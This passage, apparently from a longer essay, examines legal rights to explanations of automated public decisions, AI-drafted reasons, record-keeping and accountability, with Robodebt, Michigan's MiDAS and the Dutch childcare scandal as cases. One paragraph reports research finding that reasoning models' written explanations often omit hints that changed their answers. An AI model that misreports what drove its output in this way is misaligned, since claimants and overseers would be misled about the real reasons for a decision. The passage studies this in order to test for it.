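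Conticelli's second invented case shows the same gap. A local authority uses an AI system to assess an application to run a newspaper kiosk, considering factors such as traffic, population density and the applicant's circumstances. The authority refuses the licence solely because of the system's output, telling the applicant only that a licence would be against the public interest. She asks to see the program and is refused. The program might show her how the system produced its output, but the authority would still have to explain to her how one more kiosk would harm the public. Similarly, according to the Austrian contribution to the comparison, she must clearly understand the factors behind the refusal but may not need the source code.

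### What the EU's court requires of an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, available on BAILII), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much a person can demand to know about a score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

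An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, on the ground that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list was demanding:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score;
- the mathematical formula;
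- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Court of Justice asked for a shorter and plainer explanation. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An organisation cannot satisfy this by handing over a formula or describing every step, because most people would understand neither. It also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. For a score like CK's, the Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

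That last suggestion leaves organisations a lot of choice about what to disclose. Many different changes could have altered CK's result, and an agency may prefer to mention her income but not her postcode. The words "actually applied" protect her better, because an agency cannot satisfy them by explaining some other calculation, however clearly. If the Austrian court finds that the result the agency reported to CK differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract, the agency therefore has to explain why.

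A short explanation is also harder to check than the expert's list. The Court addressed part of this problem in its ruling on trade secrets. An organisation that considers information secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. This is a sensible compromise, but somebody has to bring the dispute before a regulator or judge. CK's case concerned a €10 phone contract, and the Court gave its answer more than five years after the earlier ruling in her favour.

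Courts elsewhere weigh commercial confidentiality against transparency differently. According to Conticelli, Italian judges treat confidentiality as secondary when a public authority uses an algorithm, and the source code may count as an administrative document. In the United States, a private developer's interests generally prevail over arguments for transparency, with a few narrow exceptions.

The right that CK relied on applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these have included some scores. The right would not cover the refusal over £18,400 if the officer really considered the evidence. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but do not have to follow it.

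### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions in which an official takes a real part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for an explanation when an authority makes a decision "on the basis of the output" from most of the Act's listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must explain what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining those elements is closer to a justification than anything CK could demand. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

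An authority might try to narrow this by citing Recital 171 in the Act's introduction, which refers to decisions "based mainly upon" an output (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*). A benefits office could claim that it based a refusal mainly on bank statements and that the flag was minor. But Article 86 itself does not contain the word "mainly", and a claimant can hardly dispute how much a flag counted until someone explains its role.

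It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponement for high-risk systems covered only three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and they do not apply to benefits systems until 2 December 2027.

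Public authorities also have until August 2030 to bring unchanged systems already in service into compliance with the Act. This transitional rule covers the whole Act, so it presumably delays Article 86 for those systems.

A Dutch claimant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 could argue that the Act already lists benefits systems and that nobody postponed the article itself. The benefits office would reply that the transitional rule covers its fraud model, and it would probably win. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer group BEUC, calls for EU guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and redress. Guidance on the starting date would also be useful.

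### When a language model drafts the reasons

A language model could produce the longer letter about the £18,400 in seconds, and it would read just as well even if no officer had thought about the brother.

According to Pasquale, Nevada's unemployment office has planned to use a Google service that would process hearing transcripts and evidence, then provide an analysis and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a disputed claim. A ruling that used to take three hours would take five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement. Few referees could read a transcript in five minutes, let alone check a draft against it. An error might also be hard to correct on appeal, because the court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

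Pasquale rejects the argument that the model is only doing the work of a law clerk, partly because a clerk has some experience of the world while a language model merely predicts the next token. This is his weaker reason because it depends on what models can do. His other reason is that the law sometimes requires the decision-maker personally to consider what people have said. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that he had considered "someone else's view of them", so even an excellent summary would not have been enough.

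In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court set aside two visa cancellations after evidence showed that the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases, which came with more than 700 pages of material. Judges do not expect a minister to read every appendix, but a record showing that an official had too little time to consider a case could discredit AI-drafted reasons in the same way.

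The draft may also misdescribe what influenced the model. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is complete.

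Newer models have replaced both of these, and a benefits file differs from a multiple-choice test, so the percentages may be very different for the model that an authority uses today. But a fraud flag in a file could easily work like the professor's remark, making a refusal more likely even though the draft letter discusses only bank statements. An authority can test for this by running the same files several times with the flag and several times without it. If the flag turns awards into refusals and the drafts never mention it, their reasons are incomplete. Nobody can run this test on an officer who has already seen the flag, and people also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own motives.

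There is still a good case for AI drafting, because a claimant is better off with a clear and accurate letter than a vague one, even if a model chose the words. An officer with a long queue may send a stock paragraph, whereas a model can cite the date and the balance, respond to each point the claimant raised, and write in plain language or in a language she reads better than English. Sales also expects that well-built systems could leave an audit trail that helps authorities give reasons.

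The officer should first write down the facts she found, the rule she applied, the weight she gave the output and her answer to the claimant's account. The model can then turn these notes into a letter, and she can check that it has added nothing. If she starts from a finished draft, she is likely to adopt its reasons as her own.

An authority could also test the letters by asking welfare advisers to read a mixture of AI-drafted and staff-written refusals, without telling them which were which, and to write down why each claim was refused. Comparing their answers with the officers' notes would show which letters conveyed the reasons.

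### What the file must hold

The letter should be short enough for the claimant to use. The file has to be fuller, because a reviewer may need to reconstruct the decision a year later. Most of what the expert wanted for CK belongs there. For the refusal over £18,400, the file should contain:

- the name and version of the system, with the threshold in force that day and, for a language model, the instructions it received;
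- the inputs as they stood at the time, including the address and income that the model used, since DWP may correct them later;
- the output exactly as the officer saw it, whether that was a score of 0.71, the words "high risk" or a complete draft letter;
- the other evidence, here the bank statements and the claimant's account of her brother's money, with a note of when the officer opened each document;
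- the weight the officer gave the output, any departure from it with the reason, and any changes she made to a draft;
- the name of the person who decided, the power that person used, and the date and time.

The authority must keep the original text of a draft, because a language model may produce different words when run again. For a risk score, it must keep the version of the model that produced the score, as well as the version number. If a supplier replaces the software every year, the contract should require the supplier to keep earlier versions working.

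DWP can keep hiding its advances model from staff and still have a complete file if it stores the score where they cannot see it until they have decided. Staff would honestly leave the model out of their reasons, so the department would have to add a sentence to the letter explaining how the request came to be reviewed.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for benefits decisions. A claimant with a good excuse for the delay can ask DWP to reconsider a decision up to 13 months after receiving it, and may then appeal. If DWP had deleted the logs after six months, it would have only the officer's memory to rely on when answering her. Keeping the logs longer also means holding sensitive data longer, so DWP should limit who can open them and delete them once the time for complaints and appeals has passed.

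## Establishing who answers when a decision was wrong

Suppose the officer stopped Friday's payment, the claimant missed her rent and lost her flat, and the fraud flag turned out to be wrong. A good file shows what the officer saw and did, but it does not settle who has to answer for the result, because the person held responsible may differ between the courts, the civil service, Parliament and DWP's contracts.

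| Who answers | To whom | For what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, as a public body | A court or tribunal | An unlawful decision, whoever caused it | The court sets the decision aside and DWP pays what it owes |
| The officer, or a manager | Their employer, and very rarely a court | Their own conduct, such as ignoring the bank statements | Retraining, discipline or, for deliberate abuse, personal liability |
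| The Secretary of State | Parliament and the voters | The policy and how the department ran it | Questions, an apology or a resignation |
| The supplier | DWP, under the contract | Software that falls short of what it promised | Repairs, a refund or damages paid to DWP |

Only DWP's legal liability is likely to get the claimant her money back, and it does not depend on blame. If the suspension was unlawful, DWP has to undo it even if the officer was careful and the analysts were competent. The supplier has no contract with the claimant, and if it built exactly the model DWP ordered, it may owe DWP nothing either.

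An official becomes personally liable to the public only in extreme cases. The main claim is misfeasance in public office, which exists in English and Australian law. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, sets out the test. The official must have acted beyond their powers, knowing this or being recklessly indifferent to it. They must also have intended or foreseen harm to the claimant, or consciously disregarded the risk of it, and the harm must have happened. An officer who trusts a fraud flag too readily falls far short of this test.

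### Six questions to ask in order

An investigator who starts from the signature on a decision may never get any further. It is better to follow the choices in roughly the order people made them:

1. Who set the objective, for instance a savings target?
2. Who chose the data, and decided what they would stand for?
3. Who approved the system, and what had they been told about it?
4. Who set the reviewers' time and powers?
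5. Who received warnings and ignored them?
6. Who signed the decision, if anybody did?

Each answer should name a person or a post and point to a document. "The department" is enough for a court deciding who must repay the money, but it does not help anyone find the choice that needs to change.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. The royal commission into the scheme described its automation as rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits.

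In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no earnings. The software spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each fortnight she claimed, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

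If she could not explain the difference, the government treated the A$5,850 as a debt. Between 2015 and 2019 it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Ministers set the objective. The 2015 budget included welfare measures meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at the Department of Human Services proposed using the data and averaging it. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned or received each fortnight.

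Cabinet approved the scheme, but the proposal put to it did not mention averaging. It stated that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Most of the ministers therefore had no way of knowing what the system did.

The Robodebt scheme reduced the demand on reviewers' time by largely removing them from the process. Extracts from the commission's report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) explain that earlier data matches had led to a manual review. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to do the checking. Self-Employed Australia, which also reproduces parts of the report, puts the planned scale at 866,857 possible overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips from five years earlier.

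Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, yet the department kept using it. A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) estimates that external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the errors, and argues that the government "gamed" this kind of review. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level decisions on benefits, so one person's win did little for anyone else. The royal commission concluded that the scheme was apparently unfair and probably illegal by the start of 2017, but the scheme ran until November 2019. Many of the debts could not be traced to an officer's signature, because the software could raise a debt without an officer considering the case.

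#### Who answered for it

The Commonwealth, as the legal body behind both departments, eventually admitted that it had no proper basis for the debts. In the first settlement, approved in 2021, it agreed to cancel them, refund the money and pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. Shared among about 394,000 people, this came to roughly A$260 each. The judge called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful.

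The royal commission reported two years later and released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action then tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known of the illegality or had been recklessly indifferent to it. In September 2025 the Commonwealth signed a new deed offering A$475 million in compensation on top of the original A$112 million, and Beach approved it in June 2026. The new deed covered the same scheme and nearly all the same victims as the 2021 settlement, but there was now much stronger evidence of what officials had known.

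Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach accepted that this would have been hard to prove, but thought that making the Commonwealth liable for its officials would have been "smooth sailing".

Individuals have faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while the Cabinet paper was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. Compelling people to answer questions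 may help an inquiry establish what happened, but it can leave prosecutors with less evidence they can use.

Morrison was one of the six, and the anti-corruption body did not find him corrupt. The royal commission had said that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the averaging and did not ask why the warning about the law had disappeared within weeks. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the later investigation attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

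The two inquiries addressed partly different questions. A minister can be honest and still fail in their job by not asking an obvious question. If ministers could always rely on their departments' advice, even when the departments had reversed it without explanation, political responsibility would mean very little.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which it began using in October 2013. The false fraud findings came from coded rules, not machine learning. When an employer's records and a claimant's did not match, the software could spread the claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread earnings over a year.

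The system then sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally given false information. It often sent these to online accounts that people no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud automatically. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

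The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The second figure shows that adding a person is not enough to prevent false accusations. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many errors they prevented.

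By the six questions, responsibility in the Michigan case falls mainly on the agency's managers. They wanted to find more fraud with less staff time, approved the rules and let a failure to reply count as evidence of guilt. Contractors built the software, but a contractor that codes a bad rule as instructed has done what the contract required.

People who had lost money sued the state in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they could not claim damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution because the legislature had not provided for any. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the state in 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement a few months later. In a separate case, claimants sued individual officials and the contractors. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the claim that officials had denied people a fair procedure to go ahead, but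 it did not establish that the officials were liable.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff checked the riskiest ones by hand. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why the model had given an application a high score, so they had to check it without knowing what was supposed to be wrong.

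The model caused only part of the harm. Separate anti-fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents, often because the parents used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families in one such investigation.

The most damaging element was a repayment rule, which some families would have faced even if the model had been perfectly fair. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and lacked receipts for €300 of its own share might owe €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

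Many people and institutions shared responsibility. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach to fraud, the tax authority chose nationality as an input, and its managers did not give reviewers the information they needed. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards parents in the case the Ombudsman was examining and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* criticised ministers, officials, the administrative courts and parliament itself.

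The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Robodebt, over which the Australian prime minister had not sacked or demoted any minister. The contrast is fair, but it makes the Dutch resignation look more significant than it was, because an election was due two months later anyway and the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government.

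The Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality. The fine publicly established that the practice was illegal, but it meant little as a financial penalty because the Minister of Finance had to pay it and the money went back to the state.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, takes its name from the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash so that the driver survives. Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can end up protecting the system instead. Blaming the nearest person, who had little control over what happened, protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

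One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misread the situation. The designers of the panel had made this mistake likely, but it was easy to call it operator error.

Reviewers in the Dutch tax office were in much the same position. Australia's aged care assessors are too, and so is the benefits officer who has 30 seconds and no file.

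The three scandals only partly fit Elish's account, though. The major inquiries mostly examined managers, ministers and legislators rather than the staff who had handled the cases. Industrial accidents happen in minutes, with an operator at the controls, whereas these schemes ran for years and were documented in memos. While the schemes were running, the people accused of owing money took most of the blame, although they had even less control than the staff. Many of Robodebt's victims told the court of their shame at being branded "welfare cheats".

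### Upstream choices and the official who signs

Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the mistake of attaching accountability to visible outcomes when the real authority lies in earlier design choices. He also distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data or poor calibration, from political errors, in which nobody with a mandate has decided how to trade one value against another.

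In Robodebt, treating an average as somebody's actual fortnightly income was an administrative error. Making people disprove a debt, to save the cost of investigating it, was a political choice that ministers should have had to defend openly. More careful review of individual debts could have corrected the administrative error case by case without anyone debating the political choice.

Santoro would require suppliers bidding for a contract to show how their systems respect limits that legislators and officials have set in advance. This is useful where an authority wants those limits and the supplier might ignore them. It would have done little to prevent Robodebt, because the people who commissioned the system wanted it to average incomes.

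A serious objection to tracing responsibility so far back is that if the minister, the analyst, the supplier and the manager all have a share, the officer who signed can blame any of them, and they can all blame each other. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Sales similarly warns that when the person named in a statute leaves the decision to others, that person may "shuffle off responsibility" that is properly theirs. Morrison, at the top of an organisation, defended himself by saying that departments had misled him, and a junior officer could use a similar defence.

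Holding a manager responsible for a wrong decision does not in itself reduce the officer's responsibility. A manager who allows 30 seconds per case is responsible for that limit. An officer who had 20 minutes and the bank statements, but didn't open them, is responsible for that failure even if somebody else set the threshold badly. Each person should answer for what they knew or ought to have known, and for what they had the power to change.

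The officer who signs a decision should be the first to explain it to the claimant, and should be able to shift responsibility upstream only with evidence. A dated email saying "I can't check these in the time you give us" is good evidence. An officer who noticed the problem and told nobody has a weaker excuse, unless they would have lost their job for speaking up. This gives staff a reason to put warnings in writing and makes those warnings harder for managers to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) similarly recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and new standards for recording important decisions and discussions.

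### Proving that a system was at fault

A claimant who wants to show that the fault arose before the official made the decision needs documents that only the authority or its supplier has. In English judicial review, courts normally rely on the duty of candour rather than ordering a public body to hand over documents. The duty requires the body to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning fully and honestly, even where this helps the other side. A body that breaches it may have to pay costs.

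The duty of candour works well when the authority understands its system and the claimant knows enough to start a case. Sales suggests that for automated systems the duty should apply before the case begins, because claimants need to know how a system works to persuade a judge that they have an arguable case.

Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, expect lawyers to rely more on documents from a system's design, and on data-protection law to obtain them. For the fraud flag, useful documents would include the memo justifying the threshold, the test results for different groups and the instructions to officers. These may reveal more than the code, which can show that the threshold is 0.20 but not that someone chose it because a higher one would have missed the savings target.

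Some of the evidence about how a decision was made may not exist. The EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit, checks applicants against tax and benefit records. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the Home Office did not keep records of these automated checks, so nobody could later audit how the system had reached a result.

A system may be hard to understand for three reasons, and each has a different remedy in court. If the authority or supplier keeps the workings secret, a judge can order disclosure to a "confidentiality ring", a small group of lawyers and experts who may not pass the material on. This protects the supplier but can leave the claimant unable to read the evidence in her own case. If lawyers cannot read the code, an expert can explain it. If the system is too complex for anyone to follow, experts can still test how its outputs change with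 its inputs, although they may never find a simple reason for a particular score.

Expert evidence is unusual in judicial review, but courts already allow it where a claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning behind a decision. Sales expects that judges may also have to hear the experts questioned in person, which is rare in these cases. This would be slow and expensive, and DWP could afford it much more easily than someone whose benefits have stopped.

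#### One bad case or a bad system?

A claimant who only wants her own payment restored is usually better off challenging the decision in her case than the whole system. She can win by showing that the officer ignored the neighbour's loan for a funeral, even if the model is excellent. But DWP can then correct her case and change nothing else. Robodebt showed how this can benefit an authority. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, leaving her little to argue about. It conceded that averaging was unlawful only when a second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case later that year.

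A challenge to the system itself must meet a stricter test. In a 2021 case known as *A*, the UK Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether officials can operate a policy lawfully, or whether it is clear from the start that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a "material and identifiable number of cases". The court did not want judges to use statistical exercises to decide how much risk of unfairness is too much.

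Claimants who face a crude rule seem to fare better under this test than those who face a subtle model. Anyone who reads a rule that averages everyone's income can see that it will produce false debts for people with irregular work. A model that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants does not itself make any decision unlawful if officers then consider each case properly. To show that officers do not, a claimant needs figures on many cases, which is the kind of evidence the court was reluctant to weigh. A harmful system built like the Dutch model could therefore be harder to challenge as a whole than Robodebt was.

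Figures from an advice centre would not be enough, because people with wrong flags are more likely to seek advice. Even if 30 of its 50 clients had wrong flags, the true rate might still be low. Sales suggests that once there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces. That seems right, since DWP, unlike the claimant, can count its wrong flags. He also suggests grouping similar claims or choosing pilot cases, as there is currently no formal process for jointly examining all the cases that involve the same algorithm.

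Asking the officer is unlikely to fill the gaps. Judicial review in England rarely involves oral evidence, and since the later *Morgan* ruling, American courts have seldom let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision.

### Remedies and their limits

A court can set aside an unlawful decision or declare what the law is. In England, it normally has to refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. Under a 2022 Act, it can also delay the effect of its order or limit that effect to the future. This may be sensible when an authority needs a month to replace a system, but it is harder to accept if people who have already lost money get nothing back.

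The time limit is another obstacle. A claimant must normally apply for judicial review promptly and within three months, but she may not discover until later that a model was involved. Sales thinks judges should be more willing to extend the deadline in such cases.

A claimant who wins does not usually get compensation, because English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful official decision. The claimant who lost her flat would get the suspended payment but not the cost of moving. She might get more if she could prove discrimination, a breach of her human rights or of data-protection law, or misfeasance. An ombudsman can recommend compensation without proof of any of these.

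When a court finds that a system has produced one unlawful decision, the system may have produced thousands more like it. Sales notes that judges have sometimes refused a remedy partly because of the disruption it would cause, and thinks they may need to make orders that give the authority time to fix a generally effective system. Courts should check claims of disruption by estimating the work involved. If rechecking a Robodebt case took half an hour, rechecking all 433,000 would take 216,500 hours, or about 140 full-time staff for a year. That is a lot of work, but not unreasonable for a government that had taken A$751 million it was not owed.

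Refunding everyone automatically is often fairer than making each victim apply, as the second Robodebt settlement shows. Its administrators expect to spend about A$57 million to process roughly 116,000 registrations, or about A$490 each, and many registrants will receive a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. Anyone who did not register in time gets nothing further. People who want more than the fixed payment must provide evidence of their losses, and compensation for a psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

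Compensation also does not change how the next system works. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

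Unlike a claimant, an auditor with real access could read the design documents before anyone is harmed, test a random sample of cases and follow a warning to the person who received it. But an auditor can be deceived, as the Ombudsman was in 2017. The royal commission therefore wanted the law to require departmental heads to ensure that their staff do their best to help the Ombudsman's investigations.
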